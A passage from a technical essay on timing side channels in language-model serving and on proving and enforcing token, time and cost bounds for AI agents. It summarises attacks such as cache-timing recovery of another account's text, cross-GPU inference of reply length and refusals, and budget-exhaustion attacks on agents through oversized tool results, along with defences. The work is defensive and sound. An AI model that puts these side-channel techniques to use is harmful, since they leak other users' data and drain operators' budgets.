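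On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive words sent by a second account they controlled. Each word came from a known list of four, so the eight words carried 16 bits in total. Reading arbitrary text is much harder, because the attacker also needs good guesses, a stable route and an entry that stays in the cache.

A gateway cannot always fix this by creating a separate account for each customer. Anthropic's direct service separates caches by workspace, and Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. A gateway with more than 100 customers must therefore either have some of them share a workspace or attach a customer identifier to each cache entry.

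### Reply length from a neighbouring GPU

A company that rents graphics processors (GPUs) instead of calling a provider may share a multi-GPU server with other tenants. Each tenant may have its own GPU, but they can all use the same controller to access the computer's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one tenant can learn about another's language model by timing reads of its own data in that memory. The attacker needs no special privileges and sends nothing to the victim.

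The victim in these tests ran a model that did not fit entirely on its GPU, so it wrote to main memory throughout generation. This traffic slowed the attacker's reads slightly. The slowdown lasted from the start of each reply to its end, so its duration revealed the reply's length.

When the researchers controlled the lengths and the attacker could separate the requests, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model stopped on its own. Across three larger models, the attack worked from start to finish on six of nine new victim processes. On the other three, the attacker's software failed to find the boundaries between requests. Requests less than about a second apart also merged into one.

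The length of a reply can reveal its meaning. If a model refuses forbidden requests in one sentence and answers others at length, a short reply is probably a refusal. The attacker distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.955 on a very small Qwen model, and 0.65 and 0.82 on two of three runs of a larger Qwen model. The method was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B and failed on Mistral 7B, which mostly answered the forbidden requests at full length.

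A standard production setup with the serving program vLLM did not leak, apparently because it wrote to main memory in short bursts. Placing tenants on different memory controllers reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. When the victim constantly accessed 256 megabytes of memory, the attacker could do no better than guess. Song and colleagues have not measured how much either remedy slows the system.

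### Why a time limit does not keep a secret

A limit on the duration of a call might seem to limit the leak as well. Take the support agent that needs 6 seconds to acknowledge a marked customer's mail and 3 seconds for anyone else's, and suppose the company guarantees an acknowledgement within 15 seconds:

```
time(marked)  =  6  ≤  15
time(others)  =  3  ≤  15
```

A customer who times the responses can still tell two runs apart when both meet the time limit. An upper bound restricts each run separately, whereas noninterference compares two runs. With a clock that measures milliseconds, a limit of 15 seconds leaves 15,000 distinguishable times, or almost 14 bits of information.

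A fixed wait of 15 seconds, as in logical execution time, would remove the leak if every run finished by then, but every customer would wait as long as the one with the slowest run.

### Releasing replies at fixed times

Between these extremes, the company can allow a few release times. If a finished reply has to wait for the next of m permitted times, an observer who watches one call sees one of m outcomes. These carry at most log₂(m) bits:

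```
1 call,    8 release times:    log₂(8)       =    3 bits
100 calls, 8 release times:    100 × log₂(8)  =  300 bits
```

The figure for 100 calls is a maximum, which a run reaches only if all 8^100 sequences of release times are possible and equally likely. Usually most replies finish in the same few slots, so their timing reveals much less. The bound is useful in a proof because it requires no knowledge of the model. A call that hasn't finished by the last slot must end there with `timeout`. If the observer can tell a timeout from a reply, the timeout counts as another outcome.

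The spacing of the slots determines how long replies are delayed. If the slots come at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 seconds, a reply that takes more than a second is released in less than twice the time it took. Eight slots two seconds apart add only about one second on average, but the last one comes at 16 seconds.

Length needs the same treatment. A reply of up to 16,384 tokens has 16,385 possible lengths, so its length can carry 14 bits even if every reply appears at the same moment. Padding each email to one of eight sizes reduces this to 3 bits.

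The delay must also happen before the observer sees the reply. The scaffold can delay an email to a customer, but an eavesdropper on the connection to the model provider sees the reply arrive before the scaffold can delay it, so only the provider can protect that connection.

### Giving both branches the same work

Another approach removes the timing difference from the program itself. In 2000, Johan Agat proposed transforming branches that depend on a secret by adding to each a dummy copy of the other. The copy takes the same time as the original but has no effect, so both branches do the same total work.

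In the support agent, this means making the extra model call for every customer and discarding the result for unmarked customers. If 1 percent of customers are marked, the company pays for 100 times as many of these calls, and everyone waits about 6 seconds.

Even then, the times may differ. Agat's method depends on the dummy taking as long as the original, which is reasonable to expect for simple arithmetic. Two model calls with different prompts, however, can generate very different numbers of tokens. Padding therefore equalises the number of calls but not their duration, and the agent would still need fixed release times to hide the remaining differences.

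### Predicting when replies will be ready

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers introduced predictive mitigation in 2010. A separate component holds the program's outputs and releases them on a schedule it announces in advance. If an output is ready on time, its timing reveals nothing, because the observer could have predicted it. If an output is late, the component switches to a slower schedule, and that switch leaks information.

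Suppose each call starts when the scaffold releases the previous reply and has an allowance of 4 seconds. When a reply is late, the allowance doubles until the reply fits, up to 256 seconds, and it never shrinks again. There are seven possible allowances. Over 100 calls, the observer sees a sequence that can only stay level or rise, and the number of such sequences is

```
C(106, 6)  ≈  1.7 billion  ≈  2^30.7
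```

so the release times of the whole run leak at most 31 bits. If each call could use any of the same seven times independently, 100 calls could leak 281 bits. More generally, the leak under a doubling scheme grows only with the square of the logarithm of the running time, whereas independent slots leak in proportion to the number of calls.

One slow reply delays all the later ones. A single call of 130 seconds raises the allowance to 256 seconds for the rest of the run, and an attacker who can make the model reason at length can cause this on purpose. The component can return to a faster schedule after a while, but each return reveals more information to the observer.

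### Labels for timing

Both methods need someone to decide which information may leak and to whom. Ford (2012), in *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control*, proposed that the operating system keep track of this with labels. Each message carries one label for its content and another for its timing. For example,

```
{ A  /  A_∞, B_f }
```

means that the content comes only from Alice's data, while the time of sending may reveal Alice's data at any rate and Bob's at up to f bits per second. The system delivers the message to an outsider only if the sender has permission to release all of this.

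To lower the rate, messages pass through a queue that releases at most one per clock tick. An observer learns only whether the queue was empty at each tick, which is at most one bit per tick. Eight ticks can therefore reveal up to 8 bits, because any combination of them may carry a message. The earlier figure for eight slots was 3 bits because a single reply can occupy only one slot.

If the support agent's mail passes through a queue that releases at most one message every 10 seconds, each message waits 5 seconds on average. The timing could still leak up to 8,640 bits a day, and the fraud mark is a single bit. A rate limit therefore slows the theft of large secrets but does not protect small ones. Ford argued for the bound informally, left the formal proof and the experiments to later work, and considered only leaks between programs inside a cloud.

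### Making cached replies look uncached

A provider can stop leaks through the cache by giving each customer a separate one. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that this lengthened the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. The overhead is smaller if customers still share the public part of their prompts, such as standard instructions. Sun and colleagues estimate that separating only the text after the public part would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent.

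The alternative is to keep the shared cache and delay the replies that benefit from it. Chu and colleagues argue against this because uncached replies vary widely in speed, so a cached reply would have to be held almost as long as the slowest uncached one takes. Caching can save up to 73 percent of the time, and users would lose most of that saving.

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, reduces this cost by delaying replies only when someone appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after the same sensitive prefix. The first passes at full speed. If a second follows soon afterwards, Mirage holds back the first token until

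```
max(actual time,  97th percentile of uncached replies)
```

and delays the rest of the stream by the same amount, so that the gaps between tokens stay natural. Meanwhile, the GPU can work on other requests. In the tests, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Delaying every sensitive request would have cost ordinary users 417 milliseconds as well. With Mirage, the attack that had succeeded for 92.4 percent of targets succeeded for 0.2 percent.

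A small signal remains because about 3 percent of uncached replies are slower than the limit, which makes them recognisable. Yan and Zhang estimate the leak at about 0.06 bits per probe. They based this estimate on the best classifier they trained, so a better one might extract more.

The exemption for the first request is a larger weakness for an agent that puts customer numbers in its prompts, because one request is enough to check one number. Mirage keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so an attacker with several accounts could apparently check several numbers. A provider can remove the exemption, but the delay is then longer for everyone. Mirage also does not cover token counts, so if the usage report lists cached tokens, the attacker can tell from it whether a number was right, regardless of how long the reply took.

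## Adding resource bounds to the proof

A proof about the support agent can cover tokens and time if it represents how much of each a call uses. The proof can still allow the reply to contain any text, but it needs limits on the tokens and time each call may use and on how much text each tool may return.

### The cost-annotated call

A cost-annotated call returns five things instead of one:

```
(value, in, out, time, status)  :=  call(history)     with output cap L, time limit D

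in      =  tokens in the history
out     ≤  L, counting reasoning tokens
time    ≤  D
status  =  complete, truncated, timeout or error
value   =  any text of at most "out" tokens, or nothing after a timeout or error
```

An opponent chooses everything except `in`, which depends on what the scaffold sends. Only the amounts are limited, so the reply can still be nonsense, half a sentence or a malicious tool request. The opponent may also combine a timeout with the largest possible `out`, because a provider can keep generating and billing after the scaffold stops waiting.

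If we erase the costs, a model call can return any text of up to L tokens, or no text. The proof about recipients already covers every text, so it needs only one more case, where the call returns no text. In that case the loop stops without sending mail.

The verification model is sound if every real call stays within the limits. This assumption about the provider concerns counts and durations, which software can enforce, rather than what the language model writes.

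### The rule for a call

Let `spent` be a ghost variable, which the program never reads. Writing |h| for the number of tokens in h, the rule for tokens is

```
wp[reply := call(history)](B)
    =  for every text v, count o and status s that the limits allow:
           B, with v in place of reply, s in place of status,
              and spent + |history| + o in place of spent
```

The rule for `havoc` also requires B to hold for every value. The new parts are the counter update and the limits on the opponent's choice. To prove an upper bound on `spent`, we only need to check the case o = L. A second ghost variable can track time in the same way.

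If the program reads the counter, as in the earlier budget check, the counter must be an ordinary variable, but the same rule applies.

### A token bound for the support agent

The bound needs four limits:

- The instructions and the ticket together have at most P = 3,000 tokens.
- Each reply has at most L = 2,000 tokens.
- Each tool result has at most R = 4,000 tokens. The scaffold keeps only the first 4,000 tokens of the matching rows.
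- The loop runs at most 20 times.

The claim is that after i rounds,

```
|history|  ≤  P + i(L + R)
spent      ≤  i(P + L) + (L + R) × i(i − 1)/2
```

Before the loop, i is 0, the history has at most P tokens and `spent` is 0, so both lines are true. Now suppose they are true after i rounds. The next call reads at most P + i(L + R) tokens and generates at most L, which brings the counter to at most

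```
i(P + L) + (L + R) × i(i − 1)/2  +  P + i(L + R)  +  L
    =  (i + 1)(P + L) + (L + R) × i(i + 1)/2
```

This is the second line with i + 1 in place of i. The scaffold then appends the reply and a result, at most L + R tokens in all, whichever branch it takes. The first line is therefore also true for i + 1. If the loop stops early, the agent uses no more tokens. After 20 rounds,

```
spent  ≤  20 × 5,000  +  6,000 × 190  =  1,240,000 tokens
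```

The bound holds whatever the replies contain, so an injected instruction or a change of model doesn't affect it while the limits stay in force. It is nearly three times the 440,000 input tokens calculated earlier for a typical run, because it allows for every reply and result being the maximum length. Each extra token in R raises the bound by 190 tokens, and each extra token in L raises it by 210.

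The proof for time is simpler. If a call takes at most 12 seconds and a tool at most 2, then 20 rounds take at most 280 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds of a five-minute deadline for everything else. Retries count as calls in both proofs. If the scaffold may try each call three times, the token bound rises to 3.72 million.

### What happens without one of the limits

If the company removes the output cap, no bound of K tokens holds for the run, because the opponent can answer the first call with K + 1 tokens.

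Now suppose replies are capped again but tool results have no limit. The opponent's first reply is a short request for a search that matches every order. If the database returns K + 1 tokens, the second call reads them all and the run again exceeds K. This can happen even if every reply is short and the database isn't adversarial. A bound based on the database's current size could become false as the company gains customers. The ticket also needs a limit, because a customer can paste a whole book into it.

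The context window still provides the looser limit of 4 million tokens mentioned earlier, if the window covers input and output together and the provider rejects longer prompts. This limit depends on the model the company uses, and a model with a window of a million tokens would raise it to 20 million.

### Hoare logics that track time

The proof above uses a form of Hoare logic. An ordinary statement in Hoare logic has the form {A} S {B}, meaning that if A is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then B is true afterwards. In the 1980s, Hanne Riis Nielson developed versions that also bound the running time. Most of the work falls to three rules:

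```
S, then T               time of S + time of T
if c, then S, else T    time of c + the larger of the times of S and T
loop of n rounds        sum of the times of the rounds
```

For example, if a call of at most 5,000 tokens leads to either a second call of at most 7,000 or a database search that uses no tokens, the limit for the whole is 12,000.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies Hoare logic to single actions of an agent, such as writing a file or sending a message. Each action comes with a proof that it was safe in the state at that moment, with safety defined by conditions such as "the path is in the sandbox". "Enough tokens remain" could be another condition. People write these conditions, and the proof cannot show that they are the right ones. The same is true of L and R. If the scaffold counts tokens differently from the provider, the calculated bill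 may be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Credit stored in data

A proof can start with an allowance of credit and use some at each step, instead of counting up. It can then save credit for later, which is the idea behind amortized analysis.

*Categorical Models of Amortized Cost* (Binder, Corfield and colleagues, 2026) illustrates amortization with a queue made of two lists. Adding an item to the front list takes 1 unit of work. Items leave from the back list, and when that list is empty, the program refills it by reversing the whole front list, which takes up to 1 unit per item. A single removal can therefore take as many units as there are items in the queue. But if we count each addition as 2 units and save the second as credit, the saved credit covers the reversals, so n operations on an initially empty queue never take more than 2n units in total.

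The same accounting works for an agent that summarises its history. Suppose the agent summarises when the history reaches 100,000 tokens, and the summary has at most 20,000. The summarising call uses up to 120,000 tokens, and at least 80,000 tokens of the history are new since the last summary. If each new token adds 1.5 units of credit, the credit covers the call.

Credit must not be copied along with the data. A program that removed items from the same old queue twice would use the same credit twice, so the type system lets a program use each value that carries credit at most once. The same problem arises when an agent forks a conversation. If three sub-agents start with copies of the history, all three may use tokens to summarise it, but the stored credit covers only one summary.

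In automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA), the type of a piece of data includes its credit, and a tool checks that the credit covers every step. *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a function that uses 2 units for each "true" in a list, 3 for each "false", and 5 at the end. If each element carries 3 units of credit and the function starts with 5 more, there is always enough credit, so 3n + 5 is an upper bound for a list of length n.

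The type system also proves lower bounds, here 2n + 5. Processing a list of 10 elements therefore uses between 25 and 35 units. Since the number of units used can take only 11 values, observing it reveals at most about 3.5 bits about the list. An upper bound alone would not give this limit, as the earlier example of the 15-second guarantee showed.

Chen and Wang's prototype verified lower bounds for all 19 of its test programs and upper bounds for 14. It could not verify an upper bound for one program, a nested loop with quadratic cost, because it supports only credit that grows linearly with the size of the data. An agent that resends its history also has quadratic cost. In a run of 20 calls, a token that enters the history after call i needs 20 − i units of credit, one for each later call that includes it. Other versions of AARA can handle polynomial costs.

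The upper bounds do not prove that a program finishes, because a program may stay within its credit and still run forever in steps that use none. For an agent, this could be a loop in the scaffold that never calls the model.

### Graded types

A graded type attaches an amount, called a grade, to the type of a computation. Binder and colleagues write `M κ τ` for a computation that uses at most κ of a resource and returns a value of type τ. A plain value has grade 0, and running two computations in sequence adds their grades. In the support agent, the first call has grade 5,000 and the second 11,000, so together they have grade 16,000.

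*Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, the system of Mannucci and Thuro, distinguishes three amounts. The budget r is what the user allows, the bound b is what the typing rules compute, and k is what the program actually uses. The main theorem is that

```
k  ≤  b  ≤  r
```

for every program without recursion. The amounts can be tokens, seconds, bytes or several of these at once. Costs in sequence add up, and for a branch the rules take the larger side.

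The theorem fails for some programs that pass functions as arguments. Suppose each function application costs 1, and consider

```
(λf. (f true, f true))  (λx. (λy. y) true)
```

The left part is a helper that calls its argument f twice. The right part is a small function whose body contains one application. Running the program adds 1 for the helper, 2 for the calls to f and 2 for the two runs of f's body, so k = 5. The rules count the body only once, when the program passes the function to the helper, so b = 4. The error can be much larger in a scaffold, which may pass its model-calling function to a helper that calls it 20 times.

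Mannucci and Thuro (2026), in *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory*, correct this by putting the cost of a function on its type and charging it at every call, which gives 5. The cost may also depend on the argument, as a model call requires:

```
call : (h : History)  →  Reply        at cost |h| + L
```

Their rule for recursion over a whole number adds the costs of the steps. For 20 steps, where step i costs P + i(L + R) + L and i runs from 0 to 19, the sum is again 1,240,000, excluding the scaffold's costs.

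Zhou and colleagues mention amortized analysis and graded types as possible extensions of their system for typed agents, which does not yet bound resources.

### Gas in Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, applies resource bounds to every program. Each machine instruction uses a number of units called gas, such as 3 for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit. If the next instruction needs more gas than remains, the machine stops and undoes the program's changes, but the sender still pays for the gas. The amount an instruction needs sometimes depends on factors such as how much memory the program uses, but the machine can calculate it before running the instruction.

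Mannucci and Thuro treat gas as a direct application of their first system, where only the price constants change between versions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine. A model call has no such constant, and Khan describes it as priced "post-hoc" because the number of output tokens is unknown until the call ends. A proof therefore has to assume that every call uses its full output cap of L tokens. If replies average 500 tokens and the cap is 2,000, the proof overstates the output by a factor of four.

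Ethereum can undo a transaction that runs out of gas because all the transaction's effects are on the blockchain. But if the support agent runs out of tokens after sending two of three emails, it can't undo those two.

### A recursive program with a known number of calls

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, built a scaffold called λ-RLM for documents that are too long for a model's context window. In an earlier design, the recursive language model, the model writes code that decides how to divide the document and when to stop. λ-RLM uses a fixed program instead:

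```
solve(text):
    if text has at most τ tokens:  return model(text)
    split text into k equal pieces
    return combine(solve(piece 1), …, solve(piece k))
```

The program stops because each level of splitting divides the length by k. For a document of n tokens, every piece fits after

```
d  =  log_k(n/τ), rounded up
```

levels. This gives k^d pieces with one model call each, plus one call at the start to classify the task. A document of 100,000 tokens with τ = 10,000 and k = 2 needs 4 levels, 16 pieces and 17 calls.

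The cost T(n) follows from the same structure. If C(τ) is the cost of a call on τ tokens and c is the cost of combining k results,

```
T(n)  =  k × T(n/k) + c,      T(τ)  =  C(τ)
```

When ordinary code combines the results at no cost, the total cost of the solution is at most (nk/τ) × C(τ), or 20 × C(10,000) in the example. This cost is proportional to the document's length because the program reads each piece only once. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that two agents with the same model can need asymptotically different numbers of calls, so changing the scaffold can reduce cost without changing the model.

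The proof of termination assumes that the model returns in bounded time on every input that fits its context window, and that every other operation finishes. The cost formula also assumes that a longer input never costs less. These assumptions are reasonable, but the published guarantee is weaker than it looks in two ways.

The paper's formula for the token cost of a call uses the expected length of the reply, so it gives an average rather than a worst case. If replies average 500 tokens under a cap of 4,000, the formula gives 210,000 tokens for the pieces of the example document. Using the cap instead gives 280,000.

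The number of calls is also too low for some of the paper's own plans, which use the model to combine results. If the model combines results at every level, the example needs 15 more calls, for a total of 32. Each of these calls takes earlier replies as input, so the input is certain to fit the context window only if replies have a length limit. In one test, combining results with the model instead of ordinary code raised the average time from 62 to 108 seconds.

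In experiments with nine models and four kinds of task, λ-RLM was 3.1 to 6.2 times as fast as the earlier design, depending on the task. Its times also varied less, with the slowest run taking 4.3 times as long as the fastest, compared with 8.9 times for the earlier design. Fixing the number of calls therefore made the duration more predictable, but it still varied widely. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task, but in only 6 of the 12 with the strongest models, which could sometimes write better plans than the fixed program.

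### Averages and adversaries

A worst-case bound covers the most expensive outcome that the limits allow. An expected bound weights each outcome by its probability:

```
worst case:    the largest cost over all permitted replies
expected:      Σ  (probability of the reply) × (cost with that reply)
```

A program can have a bound on its expected resource use even when it has no worst-case bound, as with the earlier replies that averaged 1,000 tokens but had no maximum length. But calculating the expected bound requires probabilities for the replies, and an opponent who chooses the replies need not follow those probabilities.

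Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate an expected bound for a system in which a model writes a program and a verifier checks it. The work passes through four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, independently of earlier attempts, and a failed attempt repeats the stage. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so

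```
expected attempts  =  4/δ          δ = 0.5:  8 attempts
```

The derivation is correct under these assumptions, but the paper is wrong to call 4/δ a "hard limit on computational costs". With δ = 0.5, 4/δ is 8, and a run needs more than 8 attempts whenever the first 8 include at most 3 successes. This happens with probability 93/256, so about 36 percent of runs exceed the limit.

The paper's formula for long runs is also wrong. It bounds the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)^k, where the constant is at most 8 for δ = 0.5. For k = 4 this gives at most 8/16. The true probability is 15/16, because the run finishes in 4 attempts only if all of them succeed. The correct expression is

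```
P(more than k attempts)  =  P(at most 3 successes in k attempts)
```

To cut off fewer than 1 percent of runs, an engineer would have to set the limit at 17 attempts. The published formula gives a limit of 10, which would cut off about 17 percent of runs.

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 simulated trials closely matched their prediction. The trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ, were random draws from the same probability model as the prediction and involved no language model. They confirm the predicted average for that assumed process, but they don't show that real attempts have a fixed probability of success.

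Real tasks probably differ in difficulty, which changes the result considerably. Suppose δ is 0.5 for 99 percent of tasks and 0 for the remaining 1 percent, which the model can never solve. The average success probability is 0.495, for which the formula gives about 8.1 attempts. The true average number of attempts is infinite, because the system never stops working on the unsolvable tasks. An attacker who can submit tasks needs only one of these, so a result that holds for every δ above 0 gives no guarantee against such an attacker.

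Even with a fixed δ, the average number of calls is not enough to calculate the average cost of an agent that resends its history. The support agent's first prompt has 3,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, so a run of exactly 8 calls uses 80,000 input tokens. If the number of calls instead varies around an average of 8, as in the model with δ = 0.5, the average is 88,000 tokens, because long runs use disproportionately more.

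Expected bounds help forecast the monthly bill from many ordinary runs. A limit that must hold for every run, including a hostile one, needs a worst-case bound.

### What no tool can decide

No tool can determine, for every scaffold, whether its token use has a finite limit. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program Q, we can write a scaffold that runs Q one step at a time and makes a small model call after each step. The scaffold's token use has a finite limit if and only if Q stops, so a tool that could determine this for every scaffold could also decide whether any program stops.

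This does not prevent proofs about particular scaffolds, but every sound tool will fail to find a bound for some programs that have one.

A declared step limit avoids the problem because nobody has to work out when the program would otherwise stop. The support agent's loop ends after 20 rounds even if the model never finishes its task, and Liu proves the same for loops in λ_A, provided that every call returns. If each call and each tool result also has a limit, arithmetic is enough to calculate a bound.

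The limit has to cover every part of the program that can repeat. If a tool runs code the model wrote, that code may loop forever within a single round, so it needs its own time limit. If an agent can start other agents, all the agents should count toward one shared limit.

A step limit guarantees that the agent stops but not that the customer gets an answer. The opponent in the proof can always request another search, so for any limit, some permitted run reaches it before the work is finished.

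## Enforcing the bound while the program runs

The support agent's bound of 1,240,000 tokens holds only if the limits assumed in its proof hold. The scaffold can enforce the limits on tickets, tool results and rounds by itself, but it relies on the provider to enforce the output cap.

The company may want to limit each ticket to far fewer than 1,240,000 tokens, say 50,000. No proof can show that the program as written stays within 50,000, because some permitted runs use more. The scaffold therefore has to count tokens during the run and refuse any call that the remaining budget can't cover.

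### Reserving the largest possible cost

The earlier budget check compared the total with the limit after each call, when the tokens were already gone. With reservation, the check comes first. The scaffold keeps a ledger that divides the budget H into three amounts:

```
H  =  settled  +  reserved  +  free
```

Here `settled` is the cost of finished calls, `reserved` covers calls in progress, and `free` is the rest. Each call then takes five steps:

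1. Calculate the quote q, the most that the call can cost. In tokens, this is the length of the prompt plus the output cap.
2. If `free` is at least q, move q from `free` to `reserved`. Otherwise refuse the call.
3. Send the request.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost c, move c from `reserved` to `settled`.
5. Move the remainder, q − c, back to `free`.

Suppose the support agent has a budget of 50,000 tokens, an output cap of 2,000 and typical replies of 500. Its first prompt has 3,000 tokens, so the scaffold reserves 5,000, records 3,500 as used after the reply and releases the other 1,500. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, five calls use 37,500 tokens and leave 12,500. The sixth prompt has 13,000 tokens, so the scaffold would need to reserve 15,000 and refuses the call. The earlier check would have allowed it, and a typical reply would have brought the total to 51,000.

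A refusal is a new outcome of a call, so the functional proof has to cover it. The support agent can treat a refusal like a call that returns no text.

### Why spending stays within the budget

The claim is that if no call costs more than its quote, the run never costs more than H. Before the first call, `free` equals H and the other two amounts are 0. Every later step keeps the sum at H and all three amounts at 0 or above:

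- Reserving takes q out of `free` only if `free` is at least q.
- Settling and releasing take c and q − c out of `reserved`. Together these are exactly the q that the scaffold put there, and neither is negative because c ≤ q.
- Refusing a call changes nothing.

At any moment, the true cost of the run consists of the finished calls and whatever the calls in progress have used so far. The finished calls cost `settled`. The calls in progress have used at most `reserved`, because each has used at most its quote. Therefore

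```
cost so far  ≤  settled + reserved  =  H − free  ≤  H
```

The proof holds for any number of calls and any replies, even if calls overlap. It assumes that every call goes through the ledger and that no call's actual cost exceeds its quote. It also assumes that step 2 is indivisible, although a program might carry it out as a comparison followed by a subtraction.

### Two agents and one balance

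Suppose two agents share a budget with 100 units left, each wants to make a call that costs 80, and each records the cost only when the reply arrives:

```
agent A                           agent B
reads the balance: 100
                                  reads the balance: 100
80 ≤ 100, so sends its call
                                  80 ≤ 100, so sends its call
subtracts 80, leaving 20
                                  subtracts 80, leaving −60
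```

Together they spend 160 units. Both comparisons were correct when the agents made them, so this is another time-of-check flaw, and the gap between check and update lasts as long as a model call. The comparison and the subtraction have to be atomic, meaning that nothing else can access the balance between them. Making the agents compare one at a time is not enough, because B still finds 100 units if A has compared but not yet subtracted. Once the two steps are atomic, A's reservation leaves 20 units, and the scaffold refuses B's call. Two calls can still run at the same time if the budget covers both quotes.

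Khan reproduced the race with real model calls. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is $0.00001. Each call was quoted at 31 units and cost 23. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total, so the program exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 trials. With a lock around the comparison and the reservation, it exceeded the budget in none.

The trials ran at temperature 0 and were nearly identical, so the 30 repetitions add little to the first, as Khan acknowledges. The result follows from arithmetic anyway, because three calls of 23 units total 69, which exceeds a budget of 60 but not a budget of 69.

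The locked version allowed only one call, because two quotes add up to 62. When that call finished, 37 units were free, enough for a second call. A scaffold that made refused calls wait instead of dropping them could have used more of the budget.

### A budget that the compiler protects

Khan's library, Token Budgets, uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. A budget is a value that the program can use at most once, like the credit in amortized analysis. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a smaller one. Splitting a budget produces two that add up to the original. A program does not compile if it copies a budget, gives the same budget to two sub-agents, or uses a budget after splitting it. Khan confirmed this with three Rust versions of the race.

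In the experiment with three sub-agents, splitting 60 units gave each 20. This was less than the quote of 31, so none of the calls ran. With 100 units, all three calls ran and used 69 units in total.

The compiler only protects the bookkeeping. The program enforces the spending limit by ordinary subtraction as it runs. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did equally well, with no overruns in 30 trials. The library's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. This protection is useful but narrow, because it covers only one process and none of the frameworks in Khan's catalogue of overruns uses Rust.

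Checking before the call made a larger difference than the choice of language. On a retry loop with a cap of 2,000 units, or 2 cents, five other setups exceeded the cap in all 30 of their trials, and the library never did. Three of the five limited only the number of steps or turns. The other two tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they let through the call that exceeded the cap. These trials also ran at temperature 0. In another 160 runs at four temperatures, the library never exceeded the cap or refused a call by mistake.

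### Dividing a budget among agents

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, attach a contract to each agent that states its task, its criteria for success and its limits on tokens, calls, time and money. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget B among its sub-agents, so that

```
b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ  ≤  B
```

Ye and Tan call this rule conservation. It also applies when a sub-agent delegates further, so it prevents the growth described earlier, where 421 agents each stayed within their own step limit. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and returning unused tokens to a common pool.

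In 50 research tasks, each with three agents and 100,000 tokens, no allocation broke the rule. But the rule limits only what agents receive, so their total spending can exceed B if any agent spends more than its share. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor counts tokens after a call returns, so it can't stop a call from going over budget, only prevent the next one. Ye and Tan state this limitation and call for providers to offer token reservation, but a scaffold can already reserve tokens itself if the provider enforces the output cap.

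Ye and Tan's largest reported saving probably has little to do with the token limit. Pairs of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems used an average of 3,461 tokens under a contract and 34,606 without one. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens, and token use under it had a standard deviation of about 3,200, so the limit can rarely have taken effect. They also told the contracted agents about their budget and allowed them three rounds instead of six, which probably explains most of the difference. The contracted pairs solved 37 problems and the others solved 42, a gap that could be due to chance.

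Khan found that Agent Contracts, the Rust library and the Python counter all stayed within a cap of 2,000 units. But in another of Khan's comparisons, the Agent Contracts software failed with an error in every trial, and Khan enforced its limits with separate code. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how the released software behaves.

### A gateway and a recovery pool

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) places the ledger in a gateway, a trusted component that handles every model and tool call. The agent has no credentials of its own, so a bug or an injected instruction can't make it bypass the gateway. The gateway saves each reservation before it sends the request. If the outcome of a call is unknown, the reservation stays in place.

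Before a run, the operator's software divides the task into fixed subtasks, each with a completion check based on the business records rather than the agent's claims. Each subtask receives tokens only once, in an amount based on earlier honest runs, and gets no more if it is retried or restarted.

A subtask that runs out of tokens can draw on a recovery pool, which held 10 percent of the total budget in the experiments. All subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled, and a run may make at most three recovery attempts. If every failure brought more tokens, an attacker could cause failures to obtain them.

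Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, against an agent with the same subtasks but no enforcement. In ordinary runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76 percent of the tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The strongest version of each attack gave these results:

| Attack | Tokens without enforcement | Tokens with enforcement | Change in tasks completed |
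|---|---|---|---|
| Four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Only the enlarged tool result led to a large saving. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the experiment does not separate that limit's effect from the ledger's.

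### Estimates, usage reports and hidden tokens

The proof of the spending limit holds only if c ≤ q for every call, and both numbers depend partly on the provider. To calculate q, the scaffold must predict how many input tokens the provider will bill, including any text the provider adds, such as expanded tool descriptions. Khan estimates this from the size of the request in bytes and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. In the worst case Khan observed, which involved nested tool descriptions, the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88, so doubling it was just enough.

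Cautious estimates reserve money that calls don't spend. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A method that adapts to earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the tokens beforehand brought the median close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

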